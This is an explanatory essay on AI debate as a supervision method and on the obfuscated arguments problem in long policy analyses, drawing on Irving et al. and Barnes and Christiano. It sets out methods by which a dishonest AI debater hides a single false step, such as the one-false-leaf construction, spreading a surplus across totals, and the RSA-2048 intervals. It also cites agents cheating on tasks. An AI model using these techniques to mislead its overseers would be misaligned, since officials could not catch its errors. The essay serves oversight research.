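# Obfuscated arguments in long policy analyses argued before non-expert officials

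## AI debate, policy analysis and the official who decides

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who oversee them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either decides which has won. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. A minister or agency head who has two AI advisers and cannot check their work could also use the same rules.

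Policy is a hard test for AI debate because officials act on long analyses. An estimate of what a pollution rule will cost may rest on hundreds of steps, each a claim or an inference. A flaw is a false step that makes the argument fail. A dishonest debater, the system that argues for an answer it believes is wrong, can offer an analysis in which nearly every step is sound. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to find the flaw, and the argument is then *obfuscated*.

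### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the side that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one side's win is the other's loss, and each system is trained to win as often as it can.

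These rules reward whichever system persuades the judge and don't directly reward honesty, so the scheme only works if telling the truth is the best way to persuade. Irving and colleagues' central claim was that in debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a lying system loses to an opponent that exposes the lie, and both do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They wrote that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

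A dishonest adviser is a realistic assumption. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures come from the tests behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026.

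A short debate can inform a judge about a long argument by following one path through it. The full case for an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies to the counterpoints, far too large to read, and a debate follows a single branch down. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of vacation. One system proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first system objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after any of these statements might have felt certain and been wrong, so the debate continues until one side no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind. A side that changes its answer partway through, for example to Hawaii, loses.

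A more exact method for long calculations is to narrow the dispute repeatedly until the judge can check what remains. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. The judge can't count them, but Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and Bob chooses again. After about forty rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Until then the judge has only had to add and subtract. A step small enough for the judge to check directly, like that last one, is called a leaf. A sequential argument can be narrowed in the same way. The debater states what the first half establishes, and the opponent picks which half to dispute.

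Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about what debate could achieve if the debaters had unlimited computing power and played perfectly. They replaced the human judge with a program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

- Working alone, such a judge can answer only the questions it can solve for itself.
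- With one adviser who supplies an answer and the evidence for it, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.
- With two opposed advisers and enough turns, the judge can settle every question in the class PSPACE, which covers whatever a computer can work out with a modest (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it runs.

AI debate is meant to let a weak judge get correct answers from systems exponentially more capable than itself, as long as two of them argue against each other. For example, perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is in PSPACE, but a novice can count the score at the end.

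Irving and colleagues called this an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. In their one small experiment, two systems argued over which digit an image showed, revealing a few pixels at a time to a simple classifier that acted as judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels. The more important limit for policy is that the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who always know which half of a false claim is false. A real adviser may not know. Irving and colleagues also noted that halving a simulation works only if the simulation is deterministic, which rules out any economic model that draws random shocks.

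The 2018 scheme uses debate mainly to train AI systems, and a trained system can afterwards answer without a debate. Training draws on many verdicts, so a few bad ones may do little harm, but an official deciding on a rule gets only one verdict.

### An emissions rule, from headline to leaf

Irving and colleagues had long policy documents in mind. Their example of an answer too long to show a judge is a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing (large-scale bond buying by a central bank). The debaters would reveal only small parts of it.

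An agency proposes to limit emissions from industrial boilers. Adviser A argues that the rule would bring net benefits of $400 million a year, but believes this is wrong. Adviser B argues that the rule would cost more than it is worth. The official has one afternoon to decide and no training in economics or engineering.

- A's headline figure is $1,000 million of yearly benefits less $600 million of costs. B accepts the benefits and disputes the costs.
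- The costs are $450 million for equipment and $150 million for running it. B disputes the equipment.
- The equipment figure is 3,000 boilers at $150,000 a year each. B accepts the number of boilers and disputes the cost of each.
- The cost of each is a $3 million filter spread over 20 years, leaving out interest. B disputes the 20 years.

A now has to give a source for the 20-year figure, and cites the manufacturer's data sheet in the agency's file. The official opens it and reads that the filter lasts 10 years. That doubles the yearly cost per boiler to $300,000 and the yearly equipment bill to $900 million. Total costs rise to $1,050 million a year, which exceeds the rule's benefits by $50 million.

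The official has checked some arithmetic and read one line of one page, without opening the health studies behind the benefits. This was safe because if a total is wrong and its parts add up to it, at least one part must also be wrong, and B has a strong incentive to challenge that part.

But B knew which part of A's argument to challenge at each level. Suppose instead that B has worked out from the accounts of similar plants that the rule must lose money, but doesn't know which of A's figures is wrong. Then B has to guess. If B challenges the number of boilers, the official looks it up, finds that it is 3,000, as A said, and rules for A.

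### What lands on the official's desk

Three kinds of document are likely subjects for such a debate. An economic model is a set of equations, fitted to past data or built on assumptions, that economists use to calculate how prices, jobs or output would respond to a policy. A regulatory impact analysis is the official estimate of a proposed rule's costs and benefits, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) analyses of its vehicle rules. It often uses results from several economic models. A security assessment is a judgment about what an adversary can or intends to do, or about how exposed a country or system is to attack. Some of the evidence is usually secret, and much of the evidence can be interpreted in more than one way.

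Officials seldom read any of these in full. They get a deadline and a summary based on the model's code, the technical annexes or the intelligence reports. AI may shorten the time further. In January 2026 the news organization ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write rules with Google's Gemini model. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted a rule to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. He told colleagues that getting the draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes.

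Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that an agency should use no more AI output than its staff can review. He would keep agencies from relying at all on output that takes as much effort to check as doing the work afresh. For example, a government lawyer can check an AI system's conclusion that a rule is consistent with one court case much more easily than a conclusion that it is consistent with all relevant precedent. In the terms of debate, the claim about one case is close to a leaf, and the claim about all precedent is a whole tree. Most long policy analyses would fail Ascher's test. Debate is meant to get around it by having an opponent find the one leaf worth the official's time.

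### AI in rulemaking by late 2026

US agencies were already using AI to write rules by then, though how much is hard to say. A Transportation Department staff member told ProPublica that the department had used it to draft an aviation rule that was still unpublished in January. The presenter at an internal demonstration said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. One attendee recalled that the sample document it produced there seemed to lack the actual regulatory text. Zerzan said, "We want good enough." Ascher notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts the documents needed to do so.

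The Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, made the most aggressive use of AI. *FAR from the APA* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) describes its tool SweetREX, which reviewed more than a thousand sections of housing regulations and reportedly wrote all of the deregulatory actions at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Staff who disagreed with the tool had to justify themselves in writing. This put the burden of proof on the staff, meaning they would lose if nobody could settle the matter. An official who sensed that a recommendation was wrong but couldn't say why would have had no justification to offer.

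Elsewhere the uses were more modest. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a tool that judged whether each public comment supported or opposed a proposed rule. Goldberg (2026), in *An Assessment Of EPA's Progress In Deploying Artificial Intelligence In Regulatory Decision-Making*, reviewed the 82 items in the EPA's inventory of AI uses and found many commonplace, such as scheduling and help-desk chat. One deployed system does bear on the substance of rules, because it ranks the scientific literature that staff review when they revise national air-quality standards. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, treats AI-written impact analyses as something that proponents suggest and agencies might try.

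Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which scrutinizes departments' impact assessments, uses AI to produce first drafts of its opinions. It found the tools hard to calibrate, since one setting flagged everything and another missed real gaps. The tools could check whether an assessment had followed the Treasury's method, but they could not assess whether the assumptions under a cost-benefit analysis were defensible. The committee wrote this in December 2025 and added "at least for now", so newer models may well do better. The failure still matters because a dishonest adviser would want to use a doubtful assumption inside a correct method.

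All of this probably understates how much agencies use AI. Bridget Dooling, an administrative-law scholar at Ohio State University, points out in *Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that agencies do not acknowledge AI use in specific rulemakings and that AI-generated text can pass undetected. Someone who wanted to challenge a rule on that ground would not know which rule to challenge. Ascher explains in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* (2025) that American law requires an agency that relies on a computer model to explain the model's assumptions and methodology, but he thinks it unclear whether every use of AI falls under the disclosure rules. The economist Broughel argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that if agencies' incentives stay as they are, AI may bring better-looking justifications but not better decisions.

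None of these accounts describes a government that has had rival AI advisers argue before an official. The systems in them draft, sort or recommend, and people read the result. Justin Ubert, a Transportation Department official, predicted at an AI summit in January that humans would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions", ProPublica reported. The closest proposal is Ascher's suggestion that staff have a model play devil's advocate against a draft rule. That would give the official some objections to read, but it lacks the competition that the 2018 design relied on, in which a second system wins only if the first one loses.

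## What makes an argument obfuscated

Adviser B was sure that the boiler rule would lose money but did not know which of A's figures was wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. Geoffrey Irving and others had already raised the problem in theory, but Barnes and Christiano tested debate at length with human debaters and judges, and found that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments in plain English, on ordinary physics questions.

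### The definition

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and the argument meets these conditions:

- A small number of false steps make it fail.
- It has so many steps that an opponent who searches it in any simple way is unlikely to hit a false one.
- Neither debater knows where the false steps are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

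Someone can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it fails. B was in this position because B's evidence, the accounts of similar plants, bore only on the total. Barnes and Christiano think this is common among experts. An expert can be justified in being 90% confident about many questions without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Some of what she knows comes from long experience with similar cases, and she may never have had a step-by-step argument for it.

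The other half of the definition concerns honest arguments, because some true conclusions also need long ones. Many of these are conjunctive, meaning they fail if any step fails. If thirty independent steps each have a 2% chance of being false, the chance that all thirty are true is 55%. A dishonest opponent can therefore claim, with some plausibility, that there must be a mistake somewhere.

The official hears much the same debate whether the long analysis is honest or obfuscated. One adviser says the analysis is sound enough to trust, and the other says it probably has a flaw but can't point to it. Checking a single step is unlikely to help, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one. An official who always sides with the defender will accept obfuscated arguments, and one who always sides with the doubter will reject sound analyses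 too.

The honest adviser's one way out is to persuade the official that her opponent would have found any flaw in her analysis by now. Barnes and Christiano therefore add the condition that she can't do this. The claim may be untrue, she may not know whether it is true, or she may know it only as an intuition from having seen many examples, which she can't convey in a debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a debater splits a question into parts and answers each. Only one answer is wrong, and finding it would take more computation than either debater could do.

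### The physics debates

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. In each debate, two people who knew physics well stood in for advanced AI systems. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need a good grasp of concepts and little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

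The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They chose this target, rather than just showing that debate helped judges a little, because they wanted honesty to have an advantage that was obvious to everyone taking part.

Early debates fell well short of that. Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, tended to rush. The team then tried very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. For later debates, the team screened lay judges with a short test. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, which kept out anyone who could have solved the debate problems alone.

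Dishonest debaters also used cruder tricks. They dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered the debate away from the weak parts of their case. The team responded with a fixed format in which the debaters pick one disputed claim and spend the next round only on that. Similar changes fixed most of these early problems.

The researchers found no fix for a problem that arose in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes argued both sides, so the two debaters had exactly the same knowledge. She was confident that without friction the water must squirt equally far from each pipe, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that the pressure was higher in one pipe, which would make its water squirt farther. As the honest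 debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't identify the faulty step.

A judge might have found the perpetual-motion argument more convincing and sided with her anyway. But the judge would then have been weighing two whole arguments against each other, and debate is supposed to make that unnecessary for people who don't understand the subject.

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano built dishonest arguments for three problems, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They laid each argument out as a tree, in which the dishonest answer at the top rests on dishonest answers to a few smaller questions, and each of those rests on others. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every node. Near the top of the tree, they couldn't even tell which half contained it. As far as they could judge, every physics question they had studied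 allowed an argument like this.

Barnes and Christiano also looked for signs that an argument was obfuscated. A route to the conclusion that nobody would really have taken was not a reliable sign, because an honest debater often has to take a strange route too when she spells out for the judge what she normally does by intuition. Length was no better. When they wrote out honest arguments for comparison, there were already about 30 nodes with less than half of each tree filled in. The two sides barely disagreed at the leaves. The widest gap was between a probability of nearly 100% and one of 96%, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to favor the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

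These are all worked examples, and they don't show how often debate fails. In 2021, Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that a debater can produce obfuscated arguments at will. She and her colleagues had come up with a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a person could get good at making them with practice. When a reader of *Debate update* asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". A physicist new to the arguments might have spotted some of the flaws in minutes.

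### One false leaf

Barnes and Christiano also show how to build such an argument in formal logic for any false claim F. F could be the claim that the boiler rule brings net benefits. The statement P → F means "if P then F", and in logic it is false only when P is true and F is false.

The dishonest debater picks a statement P that both debaters consider 50% likely, and argues:

1. P
2. P → F

Together these two steps imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false. It is step 2 if P is true and step 1 if P is false. The honest debater doesn't know whether P is true, so they can't say which step to attack.

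The dishonest debater now defends each step with two more steps. This requires two further statements, Q and R, which are also each 50% likely and are independent of P and of each other.

- 1.1: Q → P
- 1.2: (Q → P) → P
- 2.1: R → (P → F)
- 2.2: (R → (P → F)) → (P → F)

Leaves 1.1 and 1.2 imply P, and leaves 2.1 and 2.2 imply P → F, so the four together still imply F. Every inference is valid, and the argument's only flaw is one false leaf.

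Suppose P is false. Then P → F is true, and so are both leaves that support it, 2.1 and 2.2. If Q is true, leaf 1.1 is false because it leads from a true statement to a false one, and leaf 1.2 is true because it starts from a false statement. If Q is false, leaf 1.1 is true and leaf 1.2 is false. When P is true, leaves 1.1 and 1.2 are both true, and which of 2.1 and 2.2 is false depends in the same way on whether R is true.

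| P | The other statement that matters | The false leaf | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Q is true | 1.1 | 1/4 |
| False | Q is false | 1.2 | 1/4 |
| True | R is true | 2.1 | 1/4 |
| True | R is false | 2.2 | 1/4 |

The debater can keep splitting steps. A true step always splits into two true ones, and a false step splits into one true and one false, so at most one leaf is false. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 leaves, and an official who checks one at random has a more than 99.9% chance of picking a true one.

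Barnes and Christiano describe a version of the method that uses ordinary language instead of formulas like "(Q → P) → P", which no adviser would put in a briefing. The debater looks for a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if everyone assumes it. For the boiler rule, A might say that plants can fit their filters during scheduled shutdowns without losing any output. A argues that this is true and that it makes the rule worthwhile, then defends each of those claims in the same way. After many rounds, A is either defending something true or has collected many useful falsehoods that nobody has challenged.

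It is unclear how often this works outside logic. A comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), an essay on the mathematics of debate, points out that the dishonest debater must spread the chance of error over many leaves, and suggests that this may be hard in many subjects. The falsehoods also must not contradict one another.

Totals can hide an error in a similar way, which matters because so many policy analyses rely on them. Barnes and colleagues imagine two debaters who both know the true total of some large count but can only estimate its parts. Suppose the true total is 1,000,000 and the dishonest debater claims 1,001,000. She splits the count in two and adds about half of the surplus to her estimate for each half. Both halves look reasonable, so the honest debater has to guess which to dispute. Each further split halves the surplus. After ten splits, the part under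 dispute is too high by about one, and after a few more it is probably right. If the estimates are good, the official will check a small, correct number and rule for the wrong side.

### Prime factors

The standard illustration of the problem comes from arithmetic, where one can prove that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If an odd number n is prime, then 2 raised to the power n − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't show that its factors are 7 and 13.

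Computers use a more reliable test of this kind, called Miller–Rabin, on numbers hundreds of digits long. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the July 2026 version of their paper that there is still no known method for factoring such numbers in a time that stays manageable (polynomial) as the numbers grow.

Barnes and Christiano describe a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company made by multiplying two large primes and published as a challenge. The honest debater says it does, because a test shows that it isn't prime, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factors because it has none below X and none above X. The dishonest debater chooses X so that both debaters think the two claims are about equally likely. At least one of the claims is false, but a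 debater who could reliably tell which to dispute could factor the number.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use many intervals instead of two. The dishonest debater claims that none of them contains a factor, and whenever the opponent disputes one, she divides it into smaller intervals and makes the same claim about those. At most two intervals at each level contain a factor, and the honest debater can only guess which. With numbers this large, the guesses will almost never lead to a factor. The official could check the last step by simple division and would find that the dishonest debater was right about it.

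When the honest debater says that one of her claims is false but he can't tell which, she can make the same complaint about his proof that the test works.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. Checking the proof of a primality test is far easier than factoring RSA-2048. If an able opponent finds no mistake in the proof, it probably has none, but the judge can learn nothing from the opponent's failure to find a factor, since nobody could have found one. An honest debater could explain this to the judge, who could then refuse to accept arguments that rely on hiding something in a vast search.

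That defense depends on somebody knowing which tasks in the field are hard. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might find an argument fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. An official looking at a large economic model is more like Barnes judging a debate about quantum physics.

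It also isn't always absurd to say that a long proof must have a mistake somewhere. Mathematicians have believed incorrect proofs for years. An early version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how they defined a key condition. Three of them later found and corrected it.

### Lies, mistakes and other trouble

Officials also go wrong because of arguments that aren't obfuscated, and these call for different remedies.

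An author who knowingly lies can point to the false step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, the New York official who held enormous power without winning any election. He drafted state laws with a few key phrases that gave him that power, and the legislators who sponsored and voted for them didn't realize how much they were giving away. Moses knew where the phrases were, and an equally good lawyer on the other side might well have found them.

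The line between a lie and an obfuscated argument depends on what the opponent knows. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of one system, so whatever one knows, the other knows too. Two advisers from rival companies might not know the same things. Someone who had made a large number by multiplying two primes could argue that it has no factors, knowing which step was false, and a rival would be unable to refute it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) includes this case in its definition of the problem, which requires only that the opponent be unable to refute the argument efficiently. The 2020 definition counts it as a lie, but that doesn't make the official any better off.

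An honest mistake is one whose author believes the conclusion. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), describe a dispute at the EPA over benzene, an industrial chemical. The agency's cancer group had estimated the risk from studies of heavily exposed workers. Two EPA analysts argued that the estimate was four times too high because the group had underestimated some workers' exposure and counted deaths that didn't belong in the data. The analysts could name the steps they objected to, so a debate could have focused on those steps.

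Ambiguity lets a debater change what a step means depending on which objection the opponent raises. In the physics debates, "the iceberg" sometimes included the air bubble inside it and sometimes didn't. A could do the same with "the cost" of the boiler rule. When B disputes the figure of $600 million, A means what the owners will spend, and the figure is right. When B disputes that the rule is worth it, A means the cost to the whole economy, and the figure is too low. B can see the shift but may struggle to explain it in the time available. Barnes and colleagues' remedy was cross-examination, which is meant to commit A to one meaning.

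An argument's framing can mislead even when every statement in it is true. The dishonest side in the physics debates often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true. Nichols and Zeckhauser found a similar problem at the EPA, whose leaders usually got only a "plausible upper bound" on a cancer risk, without the most likely figure or the range. Even if that upper bound is valid, an official who compares it with a best estimate of the costs will regulate too much, and a critic can explain exactly why the comparison is wrong.

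A document dump relies on bulk. Suppose an official asks whether a port is safe from sabotage, and an adviser sends 40,000 pages of inspection records an hour before the meeting. An opponent with enough time will find the page that matters. AI advisers read quickly, so this trick should work less well against them than against people. An obfuscated argument, however, can be very short. The claim that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of ten intervals takes one sentence, and reading it faster doesn't help an opponent check it.

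### When every choice leans the same way

Some bad policy analyses don't fit the definition, which assumes that a bad argument has a few false steps and that the rest are true. Nichols and Zeckhauser studied how the EPA estimated cancer risks in the 1980s and found a long series of cautious choices. The agency counted benign tumors as well as malignant ones in laboratory animals, and it used data from the most sensitive strain. It converted animal doses to human doses by surface area, which for mice gives a risk about 13 times higher than converting by weight. Studies of chemicals tested in several species gave little reason to prefer either method.

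Choices like these can look prudent on their own, but their effects multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the analyst uses twice the expected value for each, the estimate is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times the expected risk.

Suppose A presents such a figure as the best estimate, and B knows it is far too high. When B challenges the surface-area method, the official learns that respectable scientists use it. B challenges the tumor count and gets a similar answer. A will win a debate that narrows the dispute to one input at a time, just as A would with an obfuscated argument.

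But B knows what is wrong and can explain it briefly. Every choice raises the figure, and the increases multiply. A's false step is the unstated inference that reasonable inputs must produce a reasonable estimate. The argument isn't obfuscated, because B can locate this flaw. B only needs rules that allow an attack on the inference as well as on the inputs. Barnes and Christiano's rules allow this, since a debater can dispute in each round whether the opponent's claims, taken together, support the answer.

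There may be no flaw if A is open about the leaning. One defense of cautious estimates, published by the US National Academies, is that errors are inevitable when a risk is uncertain, and an agency may deliberately prefer to err by spending too much per life saved rather than by saving too few lives. An official can reasonably share that preference, but has to know how far the estimate leans. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought that most policy makers knew they were getting upper bounds, but that far fewer knew how many upward adjustments had gone into them.

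Their example of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, is harder to classify. Decision analysts looked at just three of the choices behind its risk estimate, with two options for each. The highest of the resulting estimates was 35,000 times the lowest, and scientists at the time couldn't tell which set of choices was best. Suppose A defends the highest figure, and B has good evidence from cancer records that it is much too high. B can show the official the whole range, but neither debater can say which of A's three choices is wrong, because nobody knows the right option for any of them, just as neither debater knew whether P, Q or R was true. This comes close to an obfuscated argument, even though it has so few steps that B can go through them all in a minute.

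## Can an equally able opponent find the flaw?

Adviser B may be as capable as adviser A and still lose the debate about the boiler rule. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust a long argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw that invalidated it. The argument must therefore be short, or stay correct unless many of its steps fail. They believed that for many important decisions no such argument exists.

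### Why the opponent might fail

Their case rests on three premises:

- A debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is false.
- Searching an argument for a false step takes more work than writing the argument.
- The debater who writes the argument doesn't need to know where the false step is.

The premise about knowledge holds only when B's evidence bears on the conclusion but not on any of the steps A chose. If the accounts of similar plants list equipment costs separately from running costs, B can at least tell which of A's two cost figures is too low. An official can sometimes help B by ordering more detailed data.

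*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an important setting where the premise about how much computation the honest side needs is false, and an equally able opponent always finds the flaw. Suppose A writes out the whole analysis in steps that a person could judge. The essay's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, where one step might be to decide whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. B can follow the same instructions, compare results and point to a step where A went wrong. The honest side needs only a little more computation than the analysis took, however much the dishonest side uses. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the analysis.

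Problems arise when a justification that a person could judge is too long to write. Suppose an AI system takes 400 steps in an analysis by trained instinct, and justifying each one to the official takes 400 smaller steps. The full justification then has 160,000 steps. In a debate, adviser A writes the first 400 steps, adviser B disputes one, and A writes the 400 smaller steps that justify it, so they need only 800 steps in total. But if neither adviser knows the right answer at any of the first 400 steps, A can answer them so that exactly one answer is wrong, and B has no basis for choosing which to dispute. B then has to dispute all 400, which brings the total back to 160,000.

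A does not know where the error is, because A builds the argument from claims it considers about 50% likely. Someone who read all of A's private reasoning would find nothing about where the error is.

The 2018 theorem shows that two debaters with unlimited computing power can let a weak judge settle every question in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano think that if the debaters have realistic computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. Roughly, MA covers what a single adviser could prove by giving the judge a written proof to spot-check, so the second adviser would add very little.

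### Twenty checks among 400 steps

Suppose B can challenge 20 steps, chosen at random, in an analysis of 400. If exactly one step is false, B has a 5% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when 40 steps are false, each challenge has about a 10% chance of finding a false step. The chance that all 20 challenges miss is about 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so B finds at least one false step about 88% of the time.

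| False steps among the 400 | Chance that 20 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 380 |
| 4 | 19% | 211 |
| 10 | 40% | 103 |
| 40 | 88% | 28 |

The length of the analysis matters less than how many errors it takes to overturn the conclusion. A debate can test a long analysis quite well if its conclusion survives a few errors, a property related to stability. But a single random challenge is almost useless against a conjunctive argument, where one wrong step is enough to overturn the conclusion.

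Knowing where to look matters even more. If B can always tell which half of the remaining steps contains the false one, nine challenges are enough to narrow 400 steps to one. If B is sure only that the false step is among the 40 most doubtful, B will find it half the time with 20 checks, compared with 5% of the time if B has no idea where the flaw is.

The figures also depend on checks being scarce. The official has time for only a few in an afternoon, but B can do many more while preparing. An AI adviser can read 400 steps before the debate begins and then show the official only the one it objects to. So B would fail to find the flaw only if there were vastly more steps than that, as there can be when twenty rounds of splitting produce more than a million leaves, or if B couldn't recognize a false step. If B can check every step, the elaborate debate rules are unnecessary because, as Barnes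 and Christiano point out, both sides could write out their complete arguments and a trained checker could go through every line.

### How little the judge has to read

A theorem in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to remove the problem. The paper defines a question's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, the zeros and ones of the written record, that a judge must inspect to decide the debate correctly.

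Their method works on a calculation made of simple logical operations, each of which takes two earlier results as inputs.

1. Alice writes down the result of every operation.
2. Bob accepts the calculation or gives the address of one operation whose result doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the address, then looks up that result and its two inputs.

With s operations, an address takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads about log₂ s + 3 bits in all. The judge reads 12 bits for a calculation with 400 operations and 23 for one with a million, so a much harder calculation adds little to the judge's work.

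Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this holds for essentially everything debate can settle efficiently. For such questions, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They also proved that the judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge has to read at least about log₂ n bits, and choosing at random what to read reduces that number very little.

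None of this reduces Bob's work, because the count covers only what the judge reads. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can locate the flaw without effort. In a real debate, the judge can quickly read the nine bits that identify one step among 400, but Bob may have to search the entire analysis to find that step. The paper lists debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

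The result helps show that the difficulty lies in finding the flaw. An official with one afternoon has enough time to decide even an enormous debate if B can point to the page the flaw is on.

### An opponent that knows what the advocate knows

One reply to Barnes and Christiano is that the official can make B a copy of A and let it read everything A has read, along with A's working notes. B can then notice anything A can. If A planted a false figure on page 212, B will see the note in which A decided to do it.

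Giving A an equally able opponent, B, is a strong defense against lies like those of Robert Moses, because it guarantees that B misses nothing A knows. It helps much less against an obfuscated argument, because A doesn't know where the flaw is either.

Copies also tend to miss the same things. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to review them. Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors. The best single system caught 71 errors, and pooling different companies' models raised that to 91. Litvak didn't vary the models' settings much, so repeated runs might do better. Still, the result suggests that an official should want as opponents both a copy of A with access to A's notes, to catch lies, and some unrelated models, to catch mistakes that A's family of models tends to overlook.

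B is in a worse position if A is the stronger adviser. A may then know about a false step that B can't recognize even when examining it, so B can't refute a deliberate lie any more than an obfuscated argument. Someone who knows the secret factors of a large number has this kind of advantage, and so does a seller who knows which assets in a bundle are bad. A ministry that buys its advisers from two companies could easily end up with such a gap in ability. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models the same one-sentence instruction to referee astrophysics papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the planted errors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. All three were well-known models from major companies, so an official would have had little reason to expect such a difference.

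More computing time can make up for some of an opponent's weakness. A reply in the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that mild forms of obfuscation are common whenever the task is to find the best of something. A searches for a while and presents the best option so far, knowing that a longer search might find a better one. B can win if given more time. The official could run the debate twice, giving each side more computing time in turn, and see whether the answer changes. This would work for finding something like the cheapest filter on the market, but not for factoring large numbers, where even an enormous amount of extra time finds nothing.

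The same essay proposes a way to test A's confidence. B makes up a problem of the same kind with a solution that only B knows, and gives it to a fresh copy of A that hasn't seen the debate. In the factoring case, B multiplies two primes and asks whether the product has factors. If the copy confidently says no, B has shown that A claims to know things it doesn't. But the copy could answer that it doesn't know, and for some problems nobody can make up a convincing example with a known solution. A reply in the discussion concedes that nobody knew how to make this version work.

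### Whether such arguments are rare

Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct in most subjects, so they may hardly ever occur outside examples built to show them. B may also not need to find the flaw. If B can give a short case of its own, backed by several independent sources, the official can accept that case without knowing where A's error is. The honest side in the physics debates may have lost ground because it didn't look hard enough for arguments like that.

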